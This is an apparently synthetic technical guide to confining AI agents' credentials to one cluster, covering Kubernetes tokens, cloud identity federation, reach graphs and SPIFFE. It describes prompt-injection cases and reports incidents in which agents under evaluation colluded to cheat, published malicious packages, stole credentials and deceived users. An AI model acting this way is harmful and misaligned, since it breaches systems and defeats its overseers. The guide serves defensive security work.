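# Confining Credentials to a Single Agent Cluster

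## Agent clusters, credentials and what confinement means

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages and starting other programs. It needs credentials for almost all of these actions. Credentials are the tokens, keys, certificates and passwords that a program presents to gain access to a service. Organisations often run agents in groups, or clusters, and an intruder who takes over one cluster also gets the credentials inside it. Confining credentials to a single agent cluster means arranging them so that those used to access one cluster's resources give no access to another's.

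Suppose a company has two such groups. Its research cluster runs agents that read the web and write market reports into a document store. Its payments cluster runs agents that match invoices against a customer database and prepare transfers. The same cloud provider hosts the store and the database. One day a research agent opens a web page where someone has hidden instructions, invisible to human visitors, for any agent to copy every database it can find to an outside address, and the agent follows them.

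Suppose both clusters use one cloud key. The key must permit everything either cluster needs, including reading the customer database. The provider accepts the key and returns the data, even though the intruder never entered the payments cluster. The provider's log shows the shared key, so investigators cannot tell from it which cluster made the request. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls shared administrative tokens "incompatible with meaningful attribution". If the company withdraws the key to stop the intruder, it also stops its own payments.

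If each cluster has its own key, and the research key opens only the document store, the agent still obeys the hidden text and the market reports still leave the company. But when the agent asks for the customer database, the provider recognises the research key and refuses. The company can also withdraw that key without interrupting payments. All of this depends on the research cluster having no copy of the payments key and no way to fetch one.

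### Credentials and the checks behind them

When a service receives a request, it uses authentication to establish who or what is asking and authorisation to decide whether that party may do what it asks. With separate keys, the research agent passed authentication but failed authorisation when it asked for the customer database. With the shared key it passed both. The provider's system had not malfunctioned, since the company itself had granted the permission.

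Many of the credentials that agents use are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for using bearer tokens in web requests, specifies that a holder can use one "without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key". Anyone who finds a copy in a log file or a chat transcript can therefore use it. The alternative is a sender-constrained credential, which works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key.

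*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-held agent keys, describes the credentials agents get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Ambient means that any process in the agent's environment can pick up the secret, and exportable means that someone can copy it off the machine. The paper argues for a remedy, so it may overstate the problems, but it separates them usefully. Confining a credential to a cluster narrows its scope, but a thief can still copy it and use it within that cluster.

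The simplest credential is a random string that a service looks up in its own list. Larger systems rely on an issuer, a service that creates credentials. The issuer writes a short statement recording which program the credential belongs to, which service should accept it (the audience) and when it expires, then signs the statement with a private key. The receiving service holds the matching public key, so it can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. Any change to the statement makes the signature invalid.

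A stolen token gives the thief one program's permissions until it expires, whereas a stolen signing key lets the thief make new tokens for every program that gets its tokens from that issuer. If the research and payments clusters hold separate tokens from one issuer, they stay separate only as long as no intruder has the signing key.

The issuer and the receiving service matter because the agent cannot be relied on to limit its own access. The threat model in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) treats the issuer and the checks at the resource as trusted, and the model, everything it reads, its sub-agents and its tool servers as potentially adversarial. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with older designs, which let a program hold its own credentials and narrow them before passing them on. A paragraph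 of text can redirect an agent, so something outside the agent has to set the limits of each credential.

### Identities and secrets in Kubernetes

Many organisations run agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across many machines, called nodes. The smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node is a pod, which holds one or more containers. A Kubernetes cluster is the set of nodes under one control plane, which controls what runs where and who may do what. The control plane's API server receives requests to read or change anything in the cluster. Kubernetes can store passwords, keys and similar values in separate objects called secrets, which the control plane delivers to the pods that need them.

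*Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source agent platform that combines these parts. Each agent runs in a pod and receives its own certificate when it starts. Its tool servers run in separate containers in the same pod. The platform places secrets only in the container that needs them, usually a tool server's, and never in the container whose process drives the language model. Hidden instructions may still cause the model to misuse a tool, but they cannot make it reveal a key it never received.

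Programs in a pod identify themselves through a service account, a non-human account that exists within one Kubernetes cluster. An operator creates the account, attaches a role that lists its permissions, and assigns the account to a pod. Kubernetes then places a token for that account inside the pod. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* documentation, when a program presents the token, the API server checks its signature, start and expiry times, and audience, and whether the objects it names still exist. Since version 1.22, these tokens have been short-lived and Kubernetes has replaced them automatically. Earlier versions gave pods a static, long-lived token. A pod with no assigned account gets a default one with almost no permissions. Unless the operator turns off this automatic token placement, anyone who breaks into a pod finds a bearer credential, and how useful it is to them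 depends on the account's role.

A theft from a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 shows how much a role can matter. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026) recounts the findings of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research arm. Attackers linked to North Korea deceived a developer with a targeted message and used his open cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster, built to expose the service account token mounted in it. The token belonged to an administrative account used by an automated build-and-release system, and the API server accepted it. The attackers used the token to read secrets and plant a backdoor in a production pod, then moved on to the exchange's financial systems and stole millions. Moving from one compromised system to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement. Every check on the token could have worked as designed, because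 the problem was that the account had too many permissions. Unit 42 also saw suspicious activity suggesting token theft in 22 percent of cloud environments in 2025, though this is a looser measure than confirmed theft.

### The agent cluster and its two boundaries

An agent cluster is a group of AI agents, together with the machines and services that run them, that an organisation treats as one unit when it grants access. This unit is often a single Kubernetes cluster. The word "cluster" is ambiguous because writers use it both for a group of agents that work together and for the machines that run them. *Agyn*, for instance, uses it for the machines. A group of agents can extend beyond one set of machines or share those machines with other groups.

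Suppose the company runs its research and payments agents on the same Kubernetes cluster. Restricting a token to that Kubernetes cluster confines it to those machines but does not separate the research agents from the payments agents. Separate service accounts with narrow roles restore some of that separation. They do not help much if an intruder escapes from a research pod and takes control of the node, because the intruder can then get the credentials of any payments pod on the same node.

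The opposite arrangement is a single team of agents spread over two Kubernetes clusters. Each control plane rejects the other's tokens, so a token works only in its own cluster. An intruder who controls an agent in one cluster can still ask a teammate in the other to fetch a file with its own valid credential. The teammate can then send the file across without any token leaving its cluster. Agents can form such a team without anyone planning it. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat in a security evaluation. An inventory of the sandboxes would not have shown that these agents were working together.

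A claim that a credential is "confined to the cluster" is incomplete without a specified boundary. For an agent cluster, that boundary has to enclose both the agents that act together and the machines they run on.

### What confinement is supposed to achieve

Suppose an intruder controls every agent and machine in cluster A and can read every credential there. Those credentials are confined if no resource assigned to cluster B accepts any of them, or any further credential that the intruder can obtain by using them. For example, a research key fails this test if the customer database rejects it but it opens a store that holds the payments key. An assessment therefore has to follow chains of credentials to find the cluster's reach, meaning every resource an intruder can open from a starting point.

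Confinement in this sense limits what an intruder who has compromised cluster A can reach outside it. It does not prevent the initial compromise or protect resources inside cluster A, where the intruder now has the same access as the agents.

In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page (METR, 2026). A flaw in the application silently disabled the login, and an attacker who found the site asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used up model credits worth approximately $600,000. The stolen key opened only publicly available models. METR keeps the keys to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, separate from its general keys, and this researcher had no access to those keys. METR and its security consultants found no compromise beyond the one key.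 This is encouraging but modest evidence for separating credentials, since METR suspects that the attacker was harvesting model keys and may never have looked for anything else.

A boundary also protects sensitive data only if people store the data on the right side of it. Two months later, METR discovered that a database reachable through one of its public services contained some results from sensitive models by mistake. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models. METR saw no sign that anyone had read the sensitive results, but even the most careful separation of keys would not have prevented it, because the results were already where the public service could reach them.

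### Three causes of compromise

A cluster can come under hostile or unintended control because an outside attacker breaks in, because an agent is misled by its input, or because an agent exceeds its task unprompted. The cause matters for prevention, since a defence against one may be useless against another. It matters much less for confinement, because the payments database rejects the research key regardless of why it is presented. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, observes that the extent of the damage depends on what an agent can effectively do, and that a warning in its prompt removes none of those capabilities.

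Credentials are often the goal of an outside attack as well as the means. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes a campaign in late October and early November 2026 against Perplexity, an AI search company. The attacker used an autonomous agent to seek Amazon cloud credentials that would allow it to use frontier models at someone else's expense. The agent rotated through more than 40 throwaway accounts and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It also tried to get Perplexity's link-fetching feature to visit the internal address from which Amazon's machines collect their cloud credentials. Perplexity reports that every attempt failed. Related attacks reportedly obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, but because the companies are unnamed, it is not possible to tell how much access those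 credentials gave.

An attacker can misdirect an agent through its input without breaking in, as with the research agent and the web page. This is usually called prompt injection, which *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, defines as an attempt to redirect an agent through content that lacks the authority to instruct it. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, examines what this means for access control in scientific computing centres. In Li's example, a user asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed, and someone has planted instructions in the job log that the agent has to read. If the user also belongs to project B, the agent can read B's files, and the system records only permitted activity by a legitimate account. Li calls this a hijacked authorized agent, because the attacker steals no credential and gains no new privilege, but the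 agent acts outside its task. Li's is a position paper and reports no attack success rates. Cluster-scoped credentials would stop the agent from reading B's files only if the two projects belonged to different clusters with different credentials.

Filtering the input offers no protection when there is no planted instruction to find. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Of these, 18 come from METR's own capability evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent also took some step to deceive. The list shows that this behaviour occurs without an adversary, but not how often, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise depended largely on what companies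 chose to publish.

In some later cases, agents reached systems well outside the task's own environment. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises one involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. During an evaluation, an agent running on the model found setup instructions that referred to a nonexistent software package. It published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and within about an hour the package had run on 15 real systems. One of them, a security scanner, exposed credentials that the agent used to enter a security vendor's infrastructure. The same roundup covers the July 2026 intrusion in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder harvested cloud and cluster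 credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

Nicolas Blank of NBConsult, quoted by IT-Online, says that a conventional script follows a fixed sequence and stops when a step fails, while an agent can look for another way around the failure. He advises assuming that a capable workload in a sandbox will examine every route available to it. Under that assumption, anyone drawing up a cluster's credentials has to expect that an agent will eventually try a key forgotten in a configuration file.

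## Calculating what a compromised cluster can reach

An inventory of a cluster's credentials does not record what each one gives access to. A forgotten key in a configuration file may open nothing of value, or it may open a store that holds ten more keys. A graph of credentials and resources captures this difference. An arrow runs from each credential to every resource that accepts it, and from each resource to every credential that someone with access to it could obtain there. The cluster's reach is every resource that can be reached by following the arrows from the credentials inside it.

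An arrow can lead to a credential that already exists, such as a password in a shared document, or to one that an intruder can create. A cloud provider's access-management service therefore counts as a resource, since a program with the right permission can use it to issue a new key for someone else's account. A Kubernetes API server also counts. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube*, an article about a mapping tool of the same name, traces a path that uses both kinds of arrow. An intruder takes over a pod whose service account is allowed to read nearby secrets. One secret holds credentials for starting new workloads, which the intruder uses to start a workload under a different service account that has administrative access to the whole Kubernetes cluster. A reviewer who looked at these permissions one at a time could easily approve them all.

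### The reach procedure

Let K₀ be the set of credentials in the compromised cluster, including any that its machines can fetch on request. For any set of credentials K, let R(K) be the resources that K opens, and let C(R(K)) be the credentials that an intruder can obtain from those resources. Each round of the calculation adds the new credentials to the old ones:

Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ C(R(Kₙ))

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing. If K* is the final set, the cluster's reach is R(K*). Confinement holds if R(K*) contains only the cluster's own resources and those the organisation has deliberately shared with it. The organisation should list the shared resources before running the calculation, since afterwards it is tempting to label an unwelcome result as deliberate sharing.

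With a finite number of credentials, the procedure has to stop, because every round either adds a credential or ends the calculation. An intruder who can create keys could go on making new ones forever, so the procedure treats all the keys the intruder could create for one account as a single credential with the widest permissions the intruder could give it. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) makes a similar simplification for Amazon's cloud by assuming that an attacker who can rewrite an access policy always writes the most permissive version.

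### An example with four clusters

Suppose a company has four clusters with three resources each. If all four share one credential, an intruder in any of them can open all 12 resources. If each cluster has its own credential, and no resource holds another cluster's credential, the intruder can open only the three resources in the compromised cluster.

Now the company adds a secret store, bringing the total to 13 resources. Clusters A and B can both read it, and someone has left D's key there. For an intruder in A, K₀ contains A's key, which opens A's three resources and the store. The first round adds D's key, which opens D's three resources. Those hold no further keys, so the second round adds nothing and the calculation stops at seven resources. An intruder in B can also reach seven resources.

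| Arrangement (illustration) | A | B | C | D | Average reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common credential, 12 resources | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Separate credentials, 12 resources | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate credentials and a store holding D's key, 13 resources | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The company meant clusters A and B to share the store, but they fail the confinement test because they can also reach D's resources, which it did not intend. D passes because its own key opens nothing outside D, yet D is the cluster at risk. Its owners would learn this only by following the arrows backwards from D's resources to every cluster that can reach them.

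A cluster's reach can also grow without any change to that cluster. If an engineer in D saves C's key in one of D's databases, A and B can each reach ten resources instead of seven, and D can reach six instead of three. Removing D's key from the store would cut A and B back to four each, their own three and the store.

### Expected loss

Reach measures the damage from one compromise. A company comparing two designs also has to account for how often compromises happen. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

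Suppose a company runs ten clusters of equal value, and each has a 5 percent chance of compromise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, whether the clusters share one credential or have separate ones. With a shared credential, the company loses all ten clusters if any one is compromised, so the expected loss is 10 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 4.0 clusters. With separate credentials, it loses only the clusters that are themselves compromised, so the expected loss is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 clusters.

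A single flaw might also open all ten clusters at once, whatever credentials they use. If the chance of such a flaw is 2 percent, the expected loss with a common credential rises slightly, to 10 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.95¹⁰), or about 4.1. With separate credentials it becomes 10 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5, or about 0.7. Separation still has a far lower expected loss, but the chance of losing all ten separate clusters in the same year rises from 0.05¹⁰, roughly one in ten trillion, to 2 percent.

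The eightfold advantage of separate credentials depends entirely on the weak assumption in this calculation, that clusters are compromised independently. If all ten clusters were always compromised together, with the same 5 percent probability, the expected loss would be 0.5 in both designs and separation would gain nothing. Real clusters lie somewhere in between, because they share the same model, container images and administrators. One web page with hidden instructions can mislead agents in several clusters on the same day, and one malicious package, like the one that an agent under evaluation at Anthropic published, can run in several of them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a paper on delegation between agents, takes the compromise of a single participant as its baseline and discusses multiple compromises separately. That baseline is a reasonable starting point, but an analysis that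 considers only single compromises is optimistic for clusters built from the same parts.

Assuming equal value can also mislead. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the primary data and the recovery data. Losing a database and its backup together is much worse than losing either alone, so adding up their separate values understates the loss.

The reach graph can improve the estimate, because it shows which compromises threaten which resources. In the four-cluster example, the company loses D's resources if an intruder takes over A, B or D. If each cluster has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, and again assuming independence, the chance of losing D's resources is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, nearly triple what it would be without the one misplaced key.

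### Attack-graph methods and their results

Security researchers call this kind of map an attack graph. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) traces the formal model to Sheyner and colleagues, who represented a system as a set of states and the moves an attacker can make between them. A later tool, MulVAL, derives accurate attack paths from logical rules, but someone has to write the rules by hand for each environment.

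In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) applied attack graphs to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They drew arrows from each machine to the accounts that had logged in to it, and from each account to the groups it belonged to and the machines it could administer. An intruder who took over almost any machine could then take over many others. One cause was the use of a single powerful account to run scripts on every machine, much like the shared credential in the four-cluster example. They proposed that each script instead create a temporary local account on each machine, do its work there and delete the account. They converted one script this way, which took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

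Their software looked for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts, and an administrator accepted or rejected each proposal. The accepted changes cut by 96 percent the number of machines from which an attacker could reach a large fraction of the organisation. This figure describes reachability in one organisation's graph, not the number of attacks prevented. They studied only one organisation because the data is so sensitive. An intruder could use a complete attack graph to plan an attack.

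The closest published match to the reach procedure for cloud permissions is *TAC*, by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023). They examined more than 14,000 operations in Amazon's cloud and found five ways for an account to gain permissions. It can request them for itself, get another service to grant them, join a group or role that has them, change code that runs with them, or issue itself credentials for an account that holds them. Their tool repeatedly passes permissions along these routes until nothing changes. Their running example follows the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a virtual machine, used its role to take on a second role, and used the second role to read the stored files.

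Hu and colleagues compared their tool with three existing ones on configurations that each contained at least one such path. The figures are the share of cases each tool missed.

| Tool | 500 synthetic cases | 31 public cases | 2 real company cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

The older tools failed on both company cases because the paths had five or more steps and mixed several ways of gaining permissions. TAC took less than 40 seconds on the larger case, which had 251 accounts, roles and services and 27,939 connections. Its perfect score deserves some caution because Hu and colleagues built the synthetic cases with a language model, partly from the same Amazon documentation that supplied the tool's rules, and only two cases were real. The older tools' failures are more informative,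 since they show that a clean report from a tool that matches known patterns is weak evidence of confinement.

A second version of TAC is for companies that will not show an outside auditor their full configuration. It relies on yes-or-no questions about who holds which permission, which the company may decline to answer. With up to 100 questions, it missed 27 percent of the synthetic cases.

Shevrin and Margalit use model checking, which searches every state a system can get into for one that breaks a stated rule. In their example, a role in department 2 can create and edit other roles in its department but cannot change its own permissions, and a storage bucket's policy allows access only from department 1. An intruder with the department 2 role creates a new role, gives it full storage permissions, switches to it, deletes the bucket's policy and reads the files. A graph of the current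 policies has no arrow from department 2 to the bucket, because that arrow appears only after the intruder deletes the bucket's policy. The reach procedure should therefore treat permission to change a resource's policy as permission to open the resource.

Shevrin and Margalit also point out that an attacker may have to give up one permission to gain another. The reach procedure only adds permissions, so in such cases it overstates what an intruder can hold at one time. For a safety check, overstating reach is better than understating it. Their own search is more exact, and it found attacks of up to five steps among hundreds of resources in under a minute.

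*KubeHound* (Fox, Terriac and Schweisguth, 2023) presents a tool from the monitoring company Datadog that reads a Kubernetes cluster's configuration and draws its attack graph. On a fictional cluster with 827 pods, the tool found 66,984 paths from a container to full control of the cluster. Most were duplicates, because Kubernetes runs many copies of the same container, and removing these left 771. Only 20 paths began at a service open to the outside. The number of paths is a poor measure of reach because thousands of them can end at the same place. The tool is more useful for questions about a particular compromise. For one container, it narrowed the investigation from 300 different containers to 14.

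Fox and colleagues also tested a single repair, stopping intruders from guessing the names of stored secrets. It removed 16 of the 18 paths that began at public services, but only about 13 percent of all paths to full control. The repair would be a high priority for a company worried about outside attackers, but it would help much less against the company's own agents, which start inside the cluster.

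### What the graph leaves out

The calculated reach is complete only if the graph includes every arrow, and software flaws add arrows that no permission file contains. *KubeCap* (2026) describes a known sequence in which an attacker breaks out of a container that has excessive privileges, takes the token of an over-privileged service account on the same node, and uses it to start pods on other nodes. A company can add a known escape like this to the graph. To allow for an undiscovered escape, it can assume that any container can take over its node and repeat the calculation. The new result shows which boundaries depend on container isolation.

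Network modeling is another gap. IBM's tool does not model network connections in depth, and its links to cloud permissions are only planned, so it can miss a path that leads from Kubernetes into a cloud account. Shevrin and Margalit ignore firewalls, so some of the paths they find may be blocked in practice. A calculation can also understate reach when a service on the internal network answers anyone who connects. In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) examined 287 open-source Kubernetes applications with lateral movement in mind and found 634 network misconfigurations, many more than existing tools could find.

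Even permissions that appear in the files can be wider than they look. Kubernetes' role system can allow or forbid a user to create pods, but *KubeFence* (2025) points out that it cannot restrict individual settings in a pod's specification. Some of these settings give access to the host machine, so an arrow labelled "may create pods" may lead to the node and everything on it. Automated checks do not reliably catch such problems. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) tested ten scanners, and none covered more than 40 percent of the recommendations on roles and service accounts.

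Permissions also change after someone has drawn the graph. Dunagan and colleagues collected administrative rights through periodic scans, so their data could miss recent additions. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis whenever someone changes the configuration. That works for permissions edited in files, but an agent can gain abilities in other ways. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent's abilities depend on both its model and its tool registry, the list of tools available to it. If an operator connects a new tool that carries its own database credential, the agent can reach more even though its service account is unchanged. Building the graph from live traffic, as the paper on automated repairs does, keeps it up to date but misses permissions that no program has used, which an intruder can still use.

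Arrows between agents are the hardest to draw. An agent in A that receives a bearer credential in a message from an agent in B can use it at once, and no configuration file records the transfer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that are "non-transferable by the agent", and asks cloud platforms to bind them to the environment where the agent runs. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keys held in hardware, which would serve the same purpose. These measures stop an agent from handing over a copy of its credential, but the agent can still use it on another agent's behalf. Muruaga proves that reach cannot grow along a chain of delegation if each agent passes on no more authority than it has. However, the proof covers only delegation that the system controls, and agents may also cooperate through a message board or a shared file. If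 agents in B carry out requests from A without an independent check, a cautious analyst can assume the arrow exists and count everything that B's credentials open as within A's reach.

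## Issuing credentials that belong to one cluster

The four-cluster example assumed that each cluster had its own credential. An administrator could create a key for each cluster and copy it in, but such a key works from anywhere and keeps working until someone replaces it. Kubernetes and the major cloud providers support an alternative, workload identity federation. The cluster gives each running program, or workload, a short-lived token that identifies it, and the cloud provider exchanges the token for temporary access, so nobody has to store a cloud key in the cluster. Whether the access stays within one cluster depends on what the token contains, who signed it and which rule the provider applies to it.

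### From a new pod to a temporary cloud credential

One agent in the research cluster saves market reports in the document store. Kubernetes starts its pod at 10:00. The pod has no secret to prove where it is running, so Kubernetes relies on the kubelet, the program that manages pods on each node. After starting the pod, the kubelet requests a token for it from the API server. The API server signs the token with the cluster's private signing key, and the kubelet puts it in a file inside the pod. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* describes these steps. The token is reliable proof of where the pod is running only if the kubelet's node is trustworthy.

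The agent sends the token to the provider's token exchange service. The service can verify the token's signature because the operator has registered the research cluster with the provider as an issuer, and the API server publishes its public keys in a standard format. If the token also satisfies the provider's access rules, the service returns a temporary cloud credential, which the agent uses to save the report.

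On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed version of Kubernetes, a metadata server on every node handles the exchange for the agent's program. According to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*, the server intercepts the program's request for a cloud credential, obtains a Kubernetes token, exchanges it and returns an access token. The access token lasts one hour by default.

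The kubelet requests a new Kubernetes token once the old one has passed 80 percent of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old. It therefore replaces a one-hour token after about 48 minutes, and the program has to read the token file again to pick up the new one. If someone deletes the pod, the API server stops accepting its tokens 60 seconds after the recorded deletion time. However, according to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, an outside service that checks tokens only against the issuer's public keys will treat a deleted pod's token as valid until it expires.

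### What each field limits

The report-writing agent's token might contain the following invented values. In a real token, the issuer is a web address and the times are numbers, but the fields serve the same purpose.

| Field | Invented value | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | research-cluster | Whose signing keys can make the token valid |
| Subject | Service account "writer" in namespace "reports" | Whose permissions the holder gets |
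| Audience | cloud-token-exchange | Which service should accept the token |
| Not valid before | 10:00 | The earliest time of use |
| Expiry | 11:00 | The latest time of use |
| Pod | writer-1, with a unique identifier | Use after the pod's deletion, at services that look the pod up |

A namespace is a named division of a Kubernetes cluster, which teams use to keep their accounts and programs apart. Kubernetes builds the subject from the namespace and the account name, neither of which identifies the cluster. If the company sets up its payments cluster from the same template, a pod there can have the same subject. Only the issuer distinguishes the two pods, so a service that reads the subject but ignores the issuer will treat them as the same program.

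Using a separate token for each service, with that service as the only audience, prevents anyone who compromises one service from using its tokens at another. *KEP-1205*, the Kubernetes design document for these tokens, specifies the audience field as a list, so one token could name both the cloud exchange and a secret store. But each service would then receive a bearer credential that the other accepts, and anyone who compromised the secret store could collect agents' tokens there and present them to the cloud exchange. Kubernetes' own example shows a pod requesting a two-hour token whose only audience is a secret store.

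However, a narrow audience does not confine a token to one cluster. If the research and payments clusters use the same cloud exchange, their tokens have the same audience.

Some Kubernetes tokens last far longer than operators may expect. The default lifespan is one hour, but *kube-apiserver*, Kubernetes' reference for the API server's settings, lists an option, on by default, that extends the tokens Kubernetes adds to pods automatically to as much as one year. It exists to avoid breaking older programs that never reload their tokens. The sample token in Kubernetes' guide to configuring service accounts has a warning time about an hour after issue and an expiry 365 days after issue. The kubelet keeps replacing the token file, but a thief who copied an early version could keep using it against the API server for up to a year, as long as the pod still exists.

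Setting a lower maximum lifetime does not help, because the extension ignores the maximum. The security company Tenable publishes a configuration check that recommends turning the extension off. Even with it off, the maximum can be long. Gardener, a platform for managing many Kubernetes clusters, lets operators set it only between 30 and 90 days. The extension applies to the automatic tokens, which are for the API server. A token that the operator requests for the cloud exchange keeps the requested expiry, up to the cluster's maximum.

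### Cloud roles tied to one cluster

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a managed version of Kubernetes called Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Programs in an EKS cluster access other AWS services by taking on a role, a set of permissions that AWS grants temporarily. Each role has a trust policy that determines who may take it on.

AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts* describes a design in which every EKS cluster has its own issuer address, where AWS publishes that cluster's public keys. A complete trust policy in an AWS troubleshooting guide names one cluster's issuer, one service account in one namespace, and one audience. For the report-writing agent, the policy would allow the role only to a token from the research cluster's issuer, for the account "writer" in the namespace "reports", with AWS's token exchange as its audience. A payments pod with the same namespace and account name cannot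 take on the role, because its token comes from a different issuer.

The rule has to match the agent cluster, which may differ from the Kubernetes cluster. If research and payments agents run on the same Kubernetes cluster, their tokens have the same issuer and only the subject distinguishes them. If the research agents run on two Kubernetes clusters, the role has to accept both issuers.

A pod with a carefully written role may still be able to use a broader one. An AWS virtual machine serving as a node has its own role, which programs obtain from an internal address called the instance metadata service. AWS warns that unless operators restrict that address, containers can also use the node's role and may be able to get the roles of other pods on the same node. AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a guide to good practice on EKS, recommends a network setting that stops most pods from reaching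 the address. If the address is unrestricted, the reach calculation should include the node's role in the starting set of credentials for every pod on that node.

### Trust domains in SPIFFE

Companies that run clusters on several clouds, or on their own machines, may want identities that do not depend on one provider. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is the software most closely associated with it. A SPIRE server signs identity documents for workloads, and a helper program on each node, confusingly named the SPIRE Agent, passes them to the workloads running there. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that the server keeps a register of workloads and the conditions each must meet to get its identity, such as running on a particular node under a particular service account.

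A SPIFFE identity begins with a trust domain, the set of workloads whose identities are backed by the same issuer and keys. If each cluster has its own trust domain, every workload's name includes its cluster and each cluster has different root keys. SPIFFE's general advice is to use separate trust domains for workloads in different physical locations, or in environments with different security practices, such as a laboratory and a production system. The research and payments clusters seem to fit the second case, since research agents read arbitrary web pages and payments agents prepare transfers.

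This design makes the register sensitive. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) recommends keeping the register's records as plain text files under version control, which makes changes easy to review. But anyone who can change those files without review may be able to give a workload another workload's identity. The repository therefore belongs in the reach graph, with arrows to every identity it can assign.

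### Separate issuers or one for every cluster

With separate issuers, a company has to register each new cluster and add its issuer to the rules, which can be a lot of work if it has hundreds of roles. AWS introduced a second method, EKS Pod Identity, in 2023. The cluster still signs a token for each pod, but a helper on the node sends it to a central AWS service, which returns temporary credentials. These carry labels, called session tags, that record the cluster, namespace, service account and pod. An administrator assigns a role to a service account in a particular cluster and can make the same assignment in other clusters without editing the role's trust policy.

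| | Separate issuers | Central issuer with cluster labels |
|---|---|---|
| AWS method | IAM roles for service accounts | EKS Pod Identity |
| What distinguishes clusters | Each cluster's issuer and signing key | A cluster identifier that AWS adds to the credential |
| Adding a cluster | Register its issuer and update each role's rule | Assign existing roles to accounts in the new cluster |
| Leaving the cluster out of a rule | Not possible, because the rule has to name an issuer | Possible, and accounts with matching names may then qualify |
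| Replacing a cluster with one of the same name | The new issuer gets no access until someone adds it | The new cluster has the old identifier, so existing rules accept it |

AWS recommends Pod Identity to most EKS customers, but the choice is less clear when the goal is confinement. With separate issuers, someone has to grant each cluster access explicitly. If they forget, a program has no access, and someone will soon notice. If someone forgets to check the cluster when using a central issuer, the program gets too much access but everything appears to work, so the mistake is harder to notice.

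The designs also differ in what an intruder gains by taking over an issuer. If each cluster has its own issuer and key, a stolen signing key compromises the identities of one cluster. A stolen shared key compromises the identities of every cluster that relies on it, much like the single flaw in the expected-loss calculation that opened all ten clusters at once. Pod Identity is a partial exception because AWS runs the central service, so the service's keys are not in the customer's cluster for an intruder to steal. A company that runs its own shared issuer has to protect it as carefully as its most sensitive cluster.

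As a middle course, a SPIRE root server can give each cluster's server an intermediate signing certificate. AWS's *Implement SPIFFE/SPIRE authorization on Amazon EKS* sets up one root cluster and two child clusters this way. SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* suggests that such nesting can divide a system into separate failure domains, which helps if one server goes down but offers less protection against an intruder. All the clusters belong to one trust domain, and SPIFFE's *Deploying a Nested SPIRE Architecture* confirms that their identities verify against the same root keys. Unless something limits the names that the research server's certificate can sign, an intruder on that server could issue an identity for a payments workload. SPIFFE's *Nested SPIRE* also instructs operators to give each cluster a unique name.

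### When two clusters count as one identity

Suppose the company runs both clusters on GKE, in the same Google Cloud project. It sets them up from one template, so each has a namespace called "agents" with a service account called "worker". An administrator lets "worker" in "agents" read the customer database, meaning the one in the payments cluster. A research agent then uses its own valid token to request access to the database, and Google grants the request.

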